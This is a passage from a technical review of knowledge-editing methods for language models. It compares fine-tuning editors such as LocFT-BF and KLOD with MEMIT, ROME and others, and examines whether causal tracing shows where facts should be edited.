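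### The comparison at 3,000 edits

Yang and colleagues then compared LocFT-BF with other editors on 3,000 edits from each dataset. The models generated their own answers, without teacher forcing. Every editor's target included the end-of-answer marker. The table shows edit success in percent.

| Editor | ZsRE: Llama 3 | ZsRE: Mistral | ZsRE: Qwen2.5 | CounterFact: Llama 3 | CounterFact: Mistral | CounterFact: Qwen2.5 |
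|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.23 | 24.30 | 39.57 | 71.90 | 37.83 | 68.37 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.50 | 3.30 | 2.70 | 94.27 | 6.67 | 32.17 |
| RLEdit | 66.67 | 26.10 | 54.57 | 65.33 | 36.30 | 44.33 |
| UltraEdit | 34.93 | 40.43 | 40.10 | 68.33 | 57.60 | 41.33 |
| LocFT-BF | 98.97 | 98.93 | 98.87 | 99.73 | 99.67 | 99.73 |

LocFT-BF also led on WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real changes to Wikidata facts, scoring at least 98.87% on each model. Across the three datasets and three models, its average lead over the next best editor was 33.72 points. It never lowered a model's capability by more than 3.4 points. RLEdit and UltraEdit preserved capability about as well on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but with each of them, Mistral lost much of its capability in at least one test.

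LocFT-BF also generalized best on ZsRE, scoring 75.83% on Llama 3 compared with 59.40% for RLEdit. It took 0.27 seconds per edit on that model, while MEMIT took 9.90 and AlphaEdit 12.31.

The comparison favors LocFT-BF in two ways. First, LocFT-BF trained on all 3,000 edits in every pass, while the other editors applied them in successive batches whose size Yang and colleagues chose by trial. MEMIT successfully made 10,000 edits to GPT-J in a single batch, so some of its trouble here probably comes from applying the edits in sequence. Second, LocFT-BF used layers chosen for these three models by testing on ZsRE edits, while the other editors mostly used their published settings.

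Another test suggests that AlphaEdit's poor results on Qwen2.5 reflect a real collapse rather than a configuration error. In *KLOD*'s experiments with CounterFact, AlphaEdit's edit success on the same model was 88.05% after 1,000 edits and zero after 3,000.

### 100,000 edits and 72 billion parameters

Yang and colleagues then made 100,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. LocFT-BF kept near-perfect edit success and preserved the models' capability, though generalization declined. With RLEdit and UltraEdit, edit success was much lower throughout, and capability fell sharply after 20,000 edits.

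Searching every layer of the larger Qwen2.5 models would have taken too much compute, so the researchers either reused layer 6 or chose the layer at the same relative depth. With 1,000 edits, both rules gave at least 98.6% edit success at every size up to 72 billion parameters. Generalization was 65% to 68% in the largest model, compared with 83.40% in the smallest.

They also combined the two tests by making 100,000 edits to the 72-billion-parameter model. Edit success was 99.80%, generalization was 57.60%, and capability fell only from 64.84 to 62.54.

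### When edits arrive one at a time

Breadth-first training needs all the edits at hand, but a model in use may need a correction today and another next week. Yang and colleagues reply that edits rarely arrive strictly one by one. They suggest adding an urgent correction to the stored edits and repeating the fine-tuning. A developer can collect less urgent edits and train on them in small groups.

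Their timing figures give a rough idea of when this is practical. At 0.27 seconds per edit, one run over 3,000 edits takes about 14 minutes. Retraining on all the stored edits after every 100 new ones would take a total of about three and a half hours of computing to reach 3,000. Retraining after every edit would take about 14 days. These estimates assume that the time per edit stays constant.

Training only on the newest group would take less compute, but later groups could overwrite earlier ones, as in the depth-first experiment. Yang and colleagues did not test either strategy on edits that arrive over time. Their results show that fine-tuning can store many edits together, which is an easier task than the sequential editing that RLEdit and UltraEdit were designed for.

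### Low generalization on CounterFact

LocFT-BF generalized poorly on CounterFact, scoring 33.23% on Llama 3 and 11.77% on Qwen2.5, compared with 48.47% and 40.90% for MEMIT. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the test prompts, which place unrelated text before the original question. MEMIT and AlphaEdit train with random text before the prompt, while LocFT-BF trains on the prompt alone.

When they added five such prefixes per edit, LocFT-BF's generalization rose enough to overtake MEMIT on all three models:

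| Editor | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 48.47 | 28.17 | 40.90 |
| AlphaEdit | 39.90 | 6.70 | 18.10 |
| LocFT-BF | 33.23 | 39.53 | 11.77 |
| LocFT-BF with prefixes | 50.93 | 49.70 | 44.90 |

Edit success and capability hardly changed. This is good evidence that the missing prefixes caused most of the gap, and it is consistent with the gain Gangadhar and Stratos got from the same kind of text.

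Software details mattered even more on Llama 3. When Yang and colleagues ran LocFT-BF in LlamaFactory, a popular fine-tuning library, generalization on CounterFact was 71.53% without any prefixes, more than twice the original figure. They suggest this is partly because the library averages the loss by token instead of by example. Such a large difference between two versions of the same method makes small gaps between editors hard to interpret.

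They also used the library to train all of each model's weights. On Llama 3, this gave 95.07% generalization, but capability fell from 57.26 to 31.53. They call full fine-tuning too destructive for practical use. Their results for Llama 3 and Mistral support this, but Qwen2.5 lost at most five points of capability on any dataset and generalized better than it did with LocFT-BF.

### The missing locality test

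Yang and colleagues reported capability instead of locality because they considered capability a more direct and rigorous check for damage. In both the main results and the appendix, they reported no test of whether answers to related questions stayed the same. This is a large gap because a model can keep its MMLU score while its answers about neighboring subjects change.

*KLOD* ran the missing test on LocFT-BF, using the original code and settings and again making 3,000 edits. It measured how often the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's, so the unedited model scores 100.

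| Editor | CounterFact: Llama 3 | CounterFact: Qwen2.5 | ZsRE: Llama 3 | ZsRE: Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 15.80 | 0.07 | 36.10 | 20.38 |
| UltraEdit | 6.38 | 12.92 | 35.21 | 74.93 |
| LocFT-BF | 1.87 | 8.13 | 51.24 | 68.72 |
| KLOD | 44.75 | 29.45 | 86.47 | 78.50 |

LocFT-BF's CounterFact edits changed about 98% of Llama 3's predictions on prompts they should not have affected. Three training runs with different random seeds gave almost the same result. The other published editors also did badly on CounterFact, so the problem is not limited to fine-tuning. On Llama 3, LocFT-BF was the worst of the three editors on CounterFact but the best on ZsRE.

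Some of the changed predictions may be harmless differences in style. In a version of LocFT-BF with nearly the same locality, about 19 of the 98 points of damage came from the model giving the new answer from the edit paired with the prompt. The other 79 points came from predictions that changed to something else, which could include answers the model had learned from other edits.

The capability results also differ. In *KLOD*'s tests, the CounterFact edits reduced Llama 3's score from 62.11 to 41.92, while Yang and colleagues found almost no change. Both papers used the same five benchmarks, but even their scores for the unedited model differ, so they must have run the benchmarks differently. Both found that the ZsRE edits barely changed capability.

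### Changing the objective to protect other answers

FT-M and LocFT-BF train the model to give the new answer, but nothing in their objective discourages changes to other answers. The editor that *KLOD* introduces keeps LocFT-BF's layers and breadth-first training, and replaces only the objective:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \text{logit}(\alpha) - \text{logit}(p_t)\big) + \lambda_1 D_{KL}\big(q^{0}_t \,\|\, q_t\big)\Big] + \lambda_2 L_{\text{prompt}}$$

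Here $p_t$ is the probability of the correct answer token at its own position, and $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The first term becomes zero once $p_t$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, normally 0.85. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps pushing the probability toward 1.

The second term penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of the other tokens. The distribution $q_t$ contains the probabilities of every token except the correct one, rescaled to add up to 1, and $q^{0}_t$ is the same distribution before the edit. Suppose the model gives bronze 0.60, marble 0.30 and limestone 0.10 before the edit, and limestone 0.85, bronze 0.10 and marble 0.05 after it. Bronze is still twice as likely as marble, so the second term is zero even though the model now answers "limestone". The last term, $L_{\text{prompt}}$, penalizes changes to the model's predictions within the prompt.

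On Llama 3 and CounterFact, removing parts of the objective had these effects:

| Objective | Edit success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full KLOD objective | 99.70 | 47.37 | 44.75 |
| Without the prompt term | 99.60 | 52.05 | 41.30 |
| Without the term for other tokens | 99.70 | 52.70 | 9.15 |
| Without either | 99.72 | 61.73 | 2.02 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.77 | 55.83 | 1.87 |

The edited layer and the training procedure were the same throughout, so the difference in locality must come from the objective. Most of the gain on CounterFact came from the term for the other tokens. On ZsRE, the two protective terms contributed about equally.

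The original MEND paper tried fine-tuning with a KL penalty and found that the penalty reduced damage but prevented some edits. *KLOD* leaves the correct token out of the comparison to avoid this conflict. When the penalty included that token and there was no prompt term, locality was 32.90% instead of 41.30%.

Protection reduces generalization on Llama 3, where the standard version generalizes less well than LocFT-BF on CounterFact. Raising the threshold almost to 1 increased generalization to 62.35% and reduced locality to 19.48%. Both figures are higher than LocFT-BF's, so weaker edits do not fully explain the gain in locality. On Qwen2.5, the standard version already outperformed LocFT-BF on both measures.

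KLOD kept its advantage in locality through 150,000 ZsRE edits, after which its locality was about 60% and LocFT-BF's was about 30%, with similar edit success. However, KLOD's locality on CounterFact was below 50% after only 3,000 edits, so the new objective reduces the damage but comes nowhere near preventing it.

### Fine-tuning on free text

Fine-tuning also did better than expected when the edit was a passage of text. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* varied four settings: which answer tokens count in the loss, whether to train one layer or all, which part of a layer to train, and whether to use the model's chat format. The best version, FT-UKE, trains the second MLP matrix of one layer on the full answer and uses the chat format.

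The table compares the repaired fine-tuning baseline with two editors designed for free text, UnKE (from *Everything is Editable*) and AnyEdit. Each method edited Llama 3 8B one passage at a time. The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the output's wording matches the intended text, with 100 for an exact match. For locality, the intended text is the unedited model's output.

| Editor | UnKEBench-Loc: edit success | UnKEBench-Loc: generalization | UnKEBench-Loc: locality | AKEW-Loc: edit success | AKEW-Loc: generalization | AKEW-Loc: locality |
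|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnKE | 93.32 | 79.28 | 53.90 | 97.97 | 34.14 | 43.29 |
| AnyEdit | 99.48 | 77.62 | 60.24 | 99.99 | 43.33 | 43.33 |
| FT-UKE | 99.97 | 97.07 | 50.04 | 99.99 | 65.51 | 48.52 |

FT-UKE's main advantage is in generalization. Its lead also grew with the number of passages edited together. With 100 passages on AKEW-Loc, FT-UKE's edit success was still 99.73, compared with 75.38 for UnKE and 45.34 for AnyEdit. However, FT-UKE's generalization had fallen to 49.16 and its locality to 35.92.

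The locality results were less consistent. On Qwen2.5, AnyEdit preserved the model's output better than fine-tuning did on all three kinds of test: related Wikipedia passages, random passages and short factual questions. On Llama 3 and AKEW-Loc, fine-tuning did far better than AnyEdit on the short questions but slightly worse on related passages.

The evidence that the chat format helps is weaker than it appears. All eight scores reported for direct fine-tuning without the chat format match AlphaEdit's scores on a different model and dataset, which suggests a copying error. The AdaLoRA results don't have this problem. AdaLoRA's average ROUGE-L score over the three measures was 70.60 with the chat format and 56.34 without it.

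*AnyEdit++* (2026) also found that FT-UKE performed well on long passages, using Qwen2.5 7B and a newer Llama model. The passages ranged from mathematics and code to news and poetry. Scores improved further when the editor split each passage according to its content instead of into fixed-length pieces.

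## Whether finding a fact shows where to edit it

Locate-then-edit methods are based on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. When researchers tested this on individual facts, causal tracing results barely predicted which layer an edit would work in. The choice of layer does matter, but trying several has been a better way to find a good one.

### The assumption

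It seems reasonable to edit a fact in the layer where it is found. If one layer supplies "bronze" for the Queen Amina Statue, an edit to that layer can replace the word at its source, while an edit elsewhere would leave the old answer in place to interfere with the new one. Meng and colleagues used tracing to help choose the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, and the success of both methods seemed to support this reasoning.

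Hase and colleagues list about a dozen studies that reason this way, changing a component that seems responsible for a behavior and checking that the behavior changes. They point out that this test doesn't show that edits work better where the localization signal is stronger, or that an edit elsewhere would have worked less well.

They also found that individual facts often differ from the average. In GPT-J, many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 16 to 20. Yet ROME edits such facts successfully at layer 6.

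### Comparing edits and traces fact by fact

Hase and colleagues took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, to ensure there was some knowledge to locate. They traced each fact, restoring the outputs of five neighboring MLP layers at a time. For each layer, they recorded the largest effect at any token, as a fraction of the probability the noise had removed. They then edited each fact separately at layer 6 and at eight other layers spread through the model, and recorded the rewrite score, the graded measure of edit success.

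If finding a fact shows where to edit it, facts with a stronger trace at a layer should be easier to edit there. At layer 6, the correlation between trace strength and ease of editing was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces were very slightly harder to edit.

The researchers then used linear regression to predict the rewrite score from the edited layer, from the tracing effect, and from both together. The table shows the percentage of variance in rewrite scores that each regression explained. The two fine-tuning baselines limit how far each weight can move.

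| Editor | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| MEMIT, five layers | 67.7 | 2.4 | 67.8 |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6 | 6.2 | 75.8 |
| Fine-tuning, five layers | 77.5 | 5.5 | 77.7 |

Once the layer is known, the trace of the particular fact adds at most 0.2 percentage points.

The 94.7% figure makes ROME seem more sensitive to the choice of layer than it is. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, layer 28. Most of the variance therefore probably comes from poor edits there, and the regression is mainly evidence against using ROME at that layer. In the sweep of 160 fine-tuning locations, nearly every one also gave near-perfect edit success.

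High scores can also hide a real relationship, because they leave little variation for tracing to explain. But this can't be the whole reason for the result, because with MEMIT the choice of layer left almost a third of the variance unexplained, and tracing accounted for only 0.1 points of it.

Tracing was slightly more useful for predicting generalization. With ROME, the layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. That regression allows the relationship between tracing and generalization to differ by layer, so the improvement doesn't mean that stronger tracing effects generally go with better generalization. The tracing effect alone explained 0.1%. For locality, the layer and the tracing effect together explained 1.5%, so neither helps much in predicting which edits will affect neighboring subjects.

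Hase's team repeated the analysis with GPT-2 XL, with ZsRE, with different numbers of restored layers, and with effects measured only at the last subject token. They also tried another locating method, which sets a layer's outputs to zero and measures how much the probability of the correct answer falls. None of these changes made the located layer a useful guide to where to edit.

One possible explanation is that each fact is spread over so many layers that any edit changes part of where it is stored. To test this, the researchers selected 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, the choice of layer to edit explained 92.7% of the variance in ROME's rewrite score, and adding the trace raised this to only 92.9%.

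### Four other editing tasks

Tracing restores the correct answer when noise hides the subject, while an ordinary edit inserts a false answer when the subject is visible. Hase and colleagues designed four tasks that reduce this difference and ran all four editors on each. Their example is the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", with Spain as the correct answer and Sweden as the false one. The last column shows the largest increase in variance explained, in percentage points, from adding tracing results to the layer as a predictor.

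| Task | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the ordinary task) | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more probable while noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

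With ROME and MEMIT, tracing gave no measurable help with Fact Erasure. This is surprising because we might expect removing an old answer to require knowing its location, even if an editor can insert a new answer anywhere.

Fact Forcing is the task closest to tracing, and it was the only one with a clear positive link. The noise seems to be the reason, since it is the only difference between Fact Forcing and Fact Amplification, which also tries to make the same target word more probable. In both tracing and Fact Forcing, the model can't identify the subject, so something has to supply the missing information. An ordinary edit has to override information the model already has.

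Even in Fact Forcing, the link was weak and appeared mainly with fine-tuning. Tracing added 2.7 points when one layer was fine-tuned and 3.2 when five were, but only 0.3 with ROME and 0.9 with MEMIT. Fact Forcing also has little practical use, since nobody needs a model to answer questions about a subject it can't read.

### How an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, and ROME searches for a value at the edited layer that makes the model answer "Sweden". That value need not resemble anything the layer held before. If later layers add information that favors "Spain", the search can find a value large enough to outweigh it, or one that changes what those layers retrieve.

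They summarize the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test it, and they note one difficulty. Swapping the layers of a transformer badly damages the model, so later layers must depend on receiving certain information at certain points. This makes it unclear why an edit can supply a fact at so many depths.

If the hypothesis is correct, tracing can accurately find the states that carry a fact when the model answers normally and still be a poor guide to where to edit. Editing requires knowing which weights can change the answer, and these may include weights in many layers that contribute little to normal recall.

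### Averages and single facts

Meng and colleagues found that ROME generalized best in the middle layers, where average tracing effects peaked. This is compatible with Hase's results because Meng's team averaged over many facts before comparing layers. The invented numbers below show how both results can be true.

| | Tracing effect: layer 6 | Tracing effect: layer 20 | Rewrite score: layer 6 | Rewrite score: layer 20 |
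|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Fact B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

On average, the trace is stronger and edits work better at layer 6 than at layer 20. But fact B's trace is stronger at layer 20, even though editing it there would work less well. At layer 6, fact A's trace is four times as strong as fact B's, yet the two facts are equally easy to edit.

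The average can therefore help choose one layer for a whole model, but individual traces don't help choose one for each fact. The evidence from averages is also weak. Both curves vary smoothly with depth, so they contain far fewer independent comparisons than there are layers, and two curves may peak near the middle for different reasons.

Tracing has been a better guide to which token to edit, since ROME works best on average at the last token of the subject's name. Hase and colleagues accept this but note that a comparison for individual facts would be stronger evidence.

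Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in LLaDA and Dream, two models that write by filling in masked tokens over several steps. The main MLP effect was again in early to middle layers at the end of the subject's name. They then made batches of 500 CounterFact edits with a version of MEMIT, moving a four-layer window through the model, and compared average edit success with the average tracing effect at each depth.

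In LLaDA, the tracing effect and edit success had a rank correlation of .98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only .33, because edits still worked in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. Inaccurate tracing probably doesn't explain the low correlation, because two other methods of locating facts, one that used gradients and one that switched off MLP outputs, each had a rank correlation of .98 with tracing in Dream.

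Park and Jo traced one set of facts and edited another, so these correlations don't test whether tracing a given fact shows where to edit it. But the correlation was .98 in one model and .33 in another, so agreement in one model is not a reason to rely on tracing in the next. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing edits directly.

They also found that the best token to edit can differ from the one with the strongest tracing effect. In DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model, the effect was strongest at the first token of the subject's name, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the name's last token.

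### Does a fact have one location?

Tracing can point to different layers for the same fact depending on how it is worded, which should not happen if each fact has a definite location. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) describe software for inspecting edits and use it to trace several wordings of the same fact in GPT-2 XL. For the Eiffel Tower's location in Paris, the strongest layer was 16 with "is in the middle of", 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle, one wording traced to layer 18 and two others to layer 14.

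The results stayed in the same broad region of the model but did not identify a single layer. Benz and colleagues tried only a few examples, which they do not consider conclusive. Tracing effects also extend over many layers, so a small change in the curve can move its peak a long way. The peak is therefore a poor basis for choosing a layer, even if the region is right.

Ju, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *KLoB*, designed a larger test of this kind. They argue that a reliable locating method should meet these conditions:

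- **Consistency:** it finds the same parameters for different wordings of one fact.
- **Relevance:** its results for related facts are more alike than its results for unrelated ones.
- **Unbiasedness:** it scores parameters more evenly when the input is a string of random words, which contains no fact to find.

The consistency test has 13,675 examples, each with three wordings of one fact. A typical example for relevance pairs the country where soppressata, an Italian sausage, originated with the capital of that country. For both tests, Ju and colleagues measure how much the located parameters overlap, and adjust for the overlap expected between any two inputs:

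$$\text{RSim} = \max\left(\frac{S_{\text{cand}} - S_{\text{all}}}{1 - S_{\text{all}}},\ 0\right)$$

$S_{\text{cand}}$ is the average overlap within an example, and $S_{\text{all}}$ is the average overlap with the rest of the dataset. If three wordings share 60% of their located parameters and unrelated inputs share 20%, the score is $(0.6 - 0.2)/(1 - 0.2) = 0.5$. The adjustment lowers the score of a method that locates nearly the same parameters for every input. A method with 96% overlap within examples and 95% across the dataset scores only 0.2.

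Ju and colleagues provide the data and measures but do not use them to score any locating method. Their tests could also miss a likely fault, which is locating only the subject of a fact. The three wordings share a subject, and so do the two related sentences, so a method with this fault could pass on both consistency and relevance. After their small test with the band SMAP, Zhang and colleagues suspected that causal tracing locates only the subject. A stricter benchmark would compare different facts about one subject with different wordings of one of those facts.

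A high score on KLoB would not make a locating method useful for choosing where to edit, either. An editing method might work best on the same layer for every fact, and a locating method that always recommended that layer would score badly on KLoB.

### Choosing a layer by trial

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* shows that a single fixed layer often does nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. The researchers ran R-ROME, the corrected version of ROME, at every layer of several models. They picked the layer with the highest average edit success on about a tenth of each dataset, then tested it on the rest. The table shows edit success for GPT-2 XL, in percent under teacher forcing, using this layer, the layer chosen by causal tracing, and the best layer for each edit.

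| Dataset | Traced layer | Fixed layer chosen by trial | Best layer for each edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 96.65 | 99.62 | 100.00 |
| WikiData-recent | 96.22 | 98.87 | 99.74 |
| CounterFact | 94.20 | 97.96 | 100.00 |
| WikiBio | 68.94 | 82.56 | 88.97 |

The gap between the last two columns is the most that choosing a layer separately for each fact could add to edit success in these tests. For the three datasets of single facts, it is at most about two points. Even that overstates the possible gain, because the last column uses the best of 48 layers, chosen after seeing the results, and so benefits from luck. Tracing individual facts more accurately could therefore improve edit success only slightly here.

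WikiBio leaves more room for improvement, perhaps because its edits are whole sentences. The fixed layer used for WikiBio, chosen using only about 30 edits, still beat the traced layer by almost 14 points.

The best layers to edit differed between models but were similar across datasets. Choosing a layer using edits from a different dataset lowered edit success by only 1.8 points on average, compared with using edits from the same dataset. This suggests that how easy a layer is to edit depends more on the model than on the fact.

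On ZsRE, the traced layer was still better than the average of three random layers. The researchers also compared it with a layer chosen by their own method, Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA).

| Model | Choice of layer | Edit success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Random | 85.39 | 59.16 | 97.01 |
| GPT-2 XL | Causal tracing | 96.65 | 74.67 | 96.08 |
| GPT-2 XL | LGA | 98.51 | 81.51 | 95.43 |
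| Llama 2 7B | Random | 95.76 | 81.15 | 98.85 |
| Llama 2 7B | Causal tracing | 95.87 | 88.59 | 99.23 |
| Llama 2 7B | LGA | 96.25 | 89.88 | 99.27 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Random | 81.97 | 76.92 | 79.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Causal tracing | 85.81 | 70.41 | 94.21 |
| Gemma 3 12B | LGA | 95.35 | 87.96 | 77.36 |

Tracing clearly helped on GPT-2 XL. On Llama 2 it improved generalization but made almost no difference to edit success, and on Gemma 3 edits guided by tracing generalized less well than edits to the random layers. Three random layers are a small sample, but the results fit the view that averaged tracing finds a reasonable part of the model to edit without identifying the best layer.

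LGA avoids trying every layer. For each practice edit, it computes two gradients at layer $L$, one for the old answer $o_i$ and one for the new answer $o_i^*$. It scores the layer by how far they agree:

$$\phi_L = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(q_i, o_i)^\top\, \nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(q_i, o_i^*)$$

Here $q_i$ is the prompt and $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss. LGA discards layers with extreme values, then selects the remaining layer with the highest score. On GPT-2 XL, it was about 30 to 60 times as fast as trying every layer.

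The gradient for the old answer might seem to bring locating back in, but the evidence that it helps is limited. When the researchers used only the new answer's gradient, WikiBio results were unchanged on Llama 2 and Gemma 3. On GPT-2 XL, edit success fell from 74.84% to 40.61%. Their mathematical justification doesn't explain this drop. To first order, the smallest weight change that lowers the new answer's loss by $\delta$ has length

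$$\frac{\delta}{\|\nabla_{\theta_L}\ell(q, o^*)\|}$$

which doesn't depend on the old answer.

No layer is best on every measure. On ZsRE, R-ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL succeeded most often at layer 19 and generalized best at layer 17, while locality was highest at layer 47, the last layer. That high locality may come largely from failed edits.

Hase and colleagues found a similar conflict in GPT-J when they measured damage to the edited subject's other properties. They had the original model write short texts about each subject, then checked how improbable those texts became after the edit. Editing later layers generally gave better results on this measure, the reverse of the trend on their other measures. Choosing a layer by edit success therefore tends to increase damage to the subject's other properties.

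### Locating neurons instead of layers

The failure of layer-level tracing doesn't rule out more precise locating. FiNE, from Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, looks for individual neurons. A neuron here is one entry of the key together with the column of $W_{proj}$ that it multiplies. For answer token $t$, FiNE scores neuron $i$ by

$$c_{i,t} = k_i\,(W_U W_{proj})_{t,i}$$

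where $k_i$ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the residual stream into token scores. The second factor measures how strongly the neuron's column favors the token. A neuron therefore scores highly if it is active and pushes the model toward the old answer.

FiNE selects the highest-scoring neurons for each answer token. It excludes the last few layers because changes there damage the model's writing. Gradient descent then finds a vector to add to each selected neuron's column of weights. On Llama 2, FiNE changes about 97,000 parameters per edit on average, compared with 45 million for ROME.

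The neurons FiNE selects often have a recognizable meaning. For an edit to the Indian citizenship of the actress Pooja Hegde, the top neuron in GPT-J promoted the tokens "Delhi", "Gujarat" and "Mumbai". FiNE also had much better locality than ROME on WikiData-counterfact. On Llama 2, the edited subject's other properties stayed the same 92.6% of the time with FiNE and 49.1% with ROME.

To check how much locating the neurons contributed, Pan and colleagues then trained random neurons in the same way instead of the selected ones. The alias column is the part of portability that uses another name for the subject, and locality again covers the subject's other properties.

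| Model | Neurons | Edit success | Alias | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Located | 99.8 | 90.6 | 84.2 |
| GPT-J | Random | 85.6 | 60.8 | 85.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Located | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Random | 98.9 | 73.9 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Located | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Random | 100.0 | 79.0 | 84.1 |

Locating the neurons to edit improved results on aliases of the subject by 10 to 30 points, which is the best evidence here that finding the right components can improve an edit. It probably helps because the selected neurons activate late in the prompt and promote the answer itself, so they depend less on the subject's exact name than ROME's key does.

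But locating the right neurons explains little of FiNE's advantage over ROME in locality. When FiNE edited randomly chosen neurons instead, locality was still at least 84% on every model, far above ROME's. Most of the difference must come from the small size of the change or the way FiNE trains it.

When Pan and colleagues removed the locating step from ROME, edit success fell by only two to three points. Locality, which measures how well an edit preserves the subject's other properties, rose by 12 to 14 points, although the models' writing became more repetitive.

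FiNE's locality scores also leave out nearly all the questions most likely to expose unintended changes, because less than 1% of the locality prompts in these datasets ask about a different subject. A neuron that makes the model more likely to output "Delhi" and "Mumbai" is probably active for many Indian people, so changing it could alter the model's answers about their citizenship too. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts test for this kind of damage.

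FiNE's locality also depended on depth. Pan and colleagues restricted FiNE to one layer of Llama 2 at a time, trying five layers from layer 5 to layer 25. Edit success was at least 99% at all five, but locality rose from 80.2% at the earliest to 95.4% at the latest. ROME edits layer 5 of this model, so depth may explain part of the difference in locality between the two editors. That would not support editing at the traced location, since tracing pointed to the earlier layers.

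### From a successful edit to a claim about storage

Researchers also reason in the opposite direction. If changing a component makes a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, they may conclude that the component stored the tower's location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this kind of inference with truthfulness, a general behavior rather than a single fact.

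Wang and Veitch started from an earlier method called inference-time intervention, which trains a simple classifier on the output of each attention head to distinguish true answers from false ones. The method then selects the heads whose classifiers are most accurate and adds a fixed vector to their outputs while the model writes. In Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, changing 16 selected heads made answers more truthful. When Wang and Veitch repeated this with 16 random sets of 16 heads, the results were much worse. By the usual standard, this is strong evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

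However, the added vectors came from the same activations that the classifiers used. Heads with poor classifiers may have received poor vectors, so the comparison may have tested the vectors instead of the heads. To remove this problem, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained the model to prefer truthful answers over false ones, but restricted the change to the chosen heads. If $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer and $W$ is the matrix that adds them to the residual stream, the edit adds

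$$(a^\top o)\,W b$$

to the stream. Training finds the vectors $a$ and $b$, and $b$ is zero for every head outside the chosen set.

Applying these edits to the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the output matrices of every attention layer. But applying them to random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well. The earlier advantage of the selected heads had come largely from how the vectors were made.

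Sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behavior, so the researchers edited one head at a time. They chose 24 heads at random, and five matched the full training. None of the five had a classifier with high accuracy. If the sample is representative, around 200 heads in the model could each control truthfulness, so a successful edit at one of them can't show that truthfulness is stored there.

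The selected heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may be connected to how the model scores answers it is given, even if they have no special role in what it writes.

Wang and Veitch's result doesn't show that facts have no location, because they edited attention heads instead of MLP layers, and truthfulness may be spread more widely than a single fact. It does weaken the argument that ROME's success shows facts are stored in the middle MLP layers, especially since ROME also works at most other layers. An edit supports a claim about where a fact is stored only if it does better than an equally well-trained edit elsewhere. Editing the neurons FiNE locates passes this test for aliases, but on GPT-J and Llama 2, editing random neurons preserved some of the subject's other facts better.

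## What an edit changes inside the network

An edit can change a model's answer by replacing the old fact, or by leaving it in the network and preventing its retrieval. For ROME and MEMIT, the evidence favors the second explanation, because removing some of the edited layer's weights brings back most of the original answers. But most of the internal changes researchers have found occur with both strong and weak editing methods, so they explain little of why some methods outperform others.

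### One mask that reverses many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for weights that all edits depend on. They made 3,000 separate ROME edits, each of which produced its own edited matrix $W'_i$. They then trained a single mask $K$, a matrix of zeros and ones with the same shape, and multiplied every edited matrix by it, entry by entry:

$$W'_i \odot K$$

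A one keeps a weight and a zero removes it. Only the mask changed during training, and all the edits shared it, so training favored zeros that undo many edits at once. The loss was

$$L = \beta D_{KL} + \max(0,\ s - 0.10) + \max\left(0,\ 3 - \log\frac{P(o)}{P(o_*)}\right)$$

The first term keeps the masked model's predictions close to those of the unedited model. The second adds a penalty when $s$, the share of weights removed, exceeds 10%. The third reaches zero once the old answer $o$ is about 20 times as probable as the new answer $o_*$.

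For MEMIT, Holmov and colleagues trained the mask on one batch of 1,000 edits, tested it on another, and applied it only to the last edited layer. The table shows results for edits not in the training data. An edit counts as reversed if the old answer is again more probable than the new one. Before masking, the old answer was more probable for at most 7.2% of edits.

| Editor | Model | Weights removed | Edits reversed | Top answer same as before editing |
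|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
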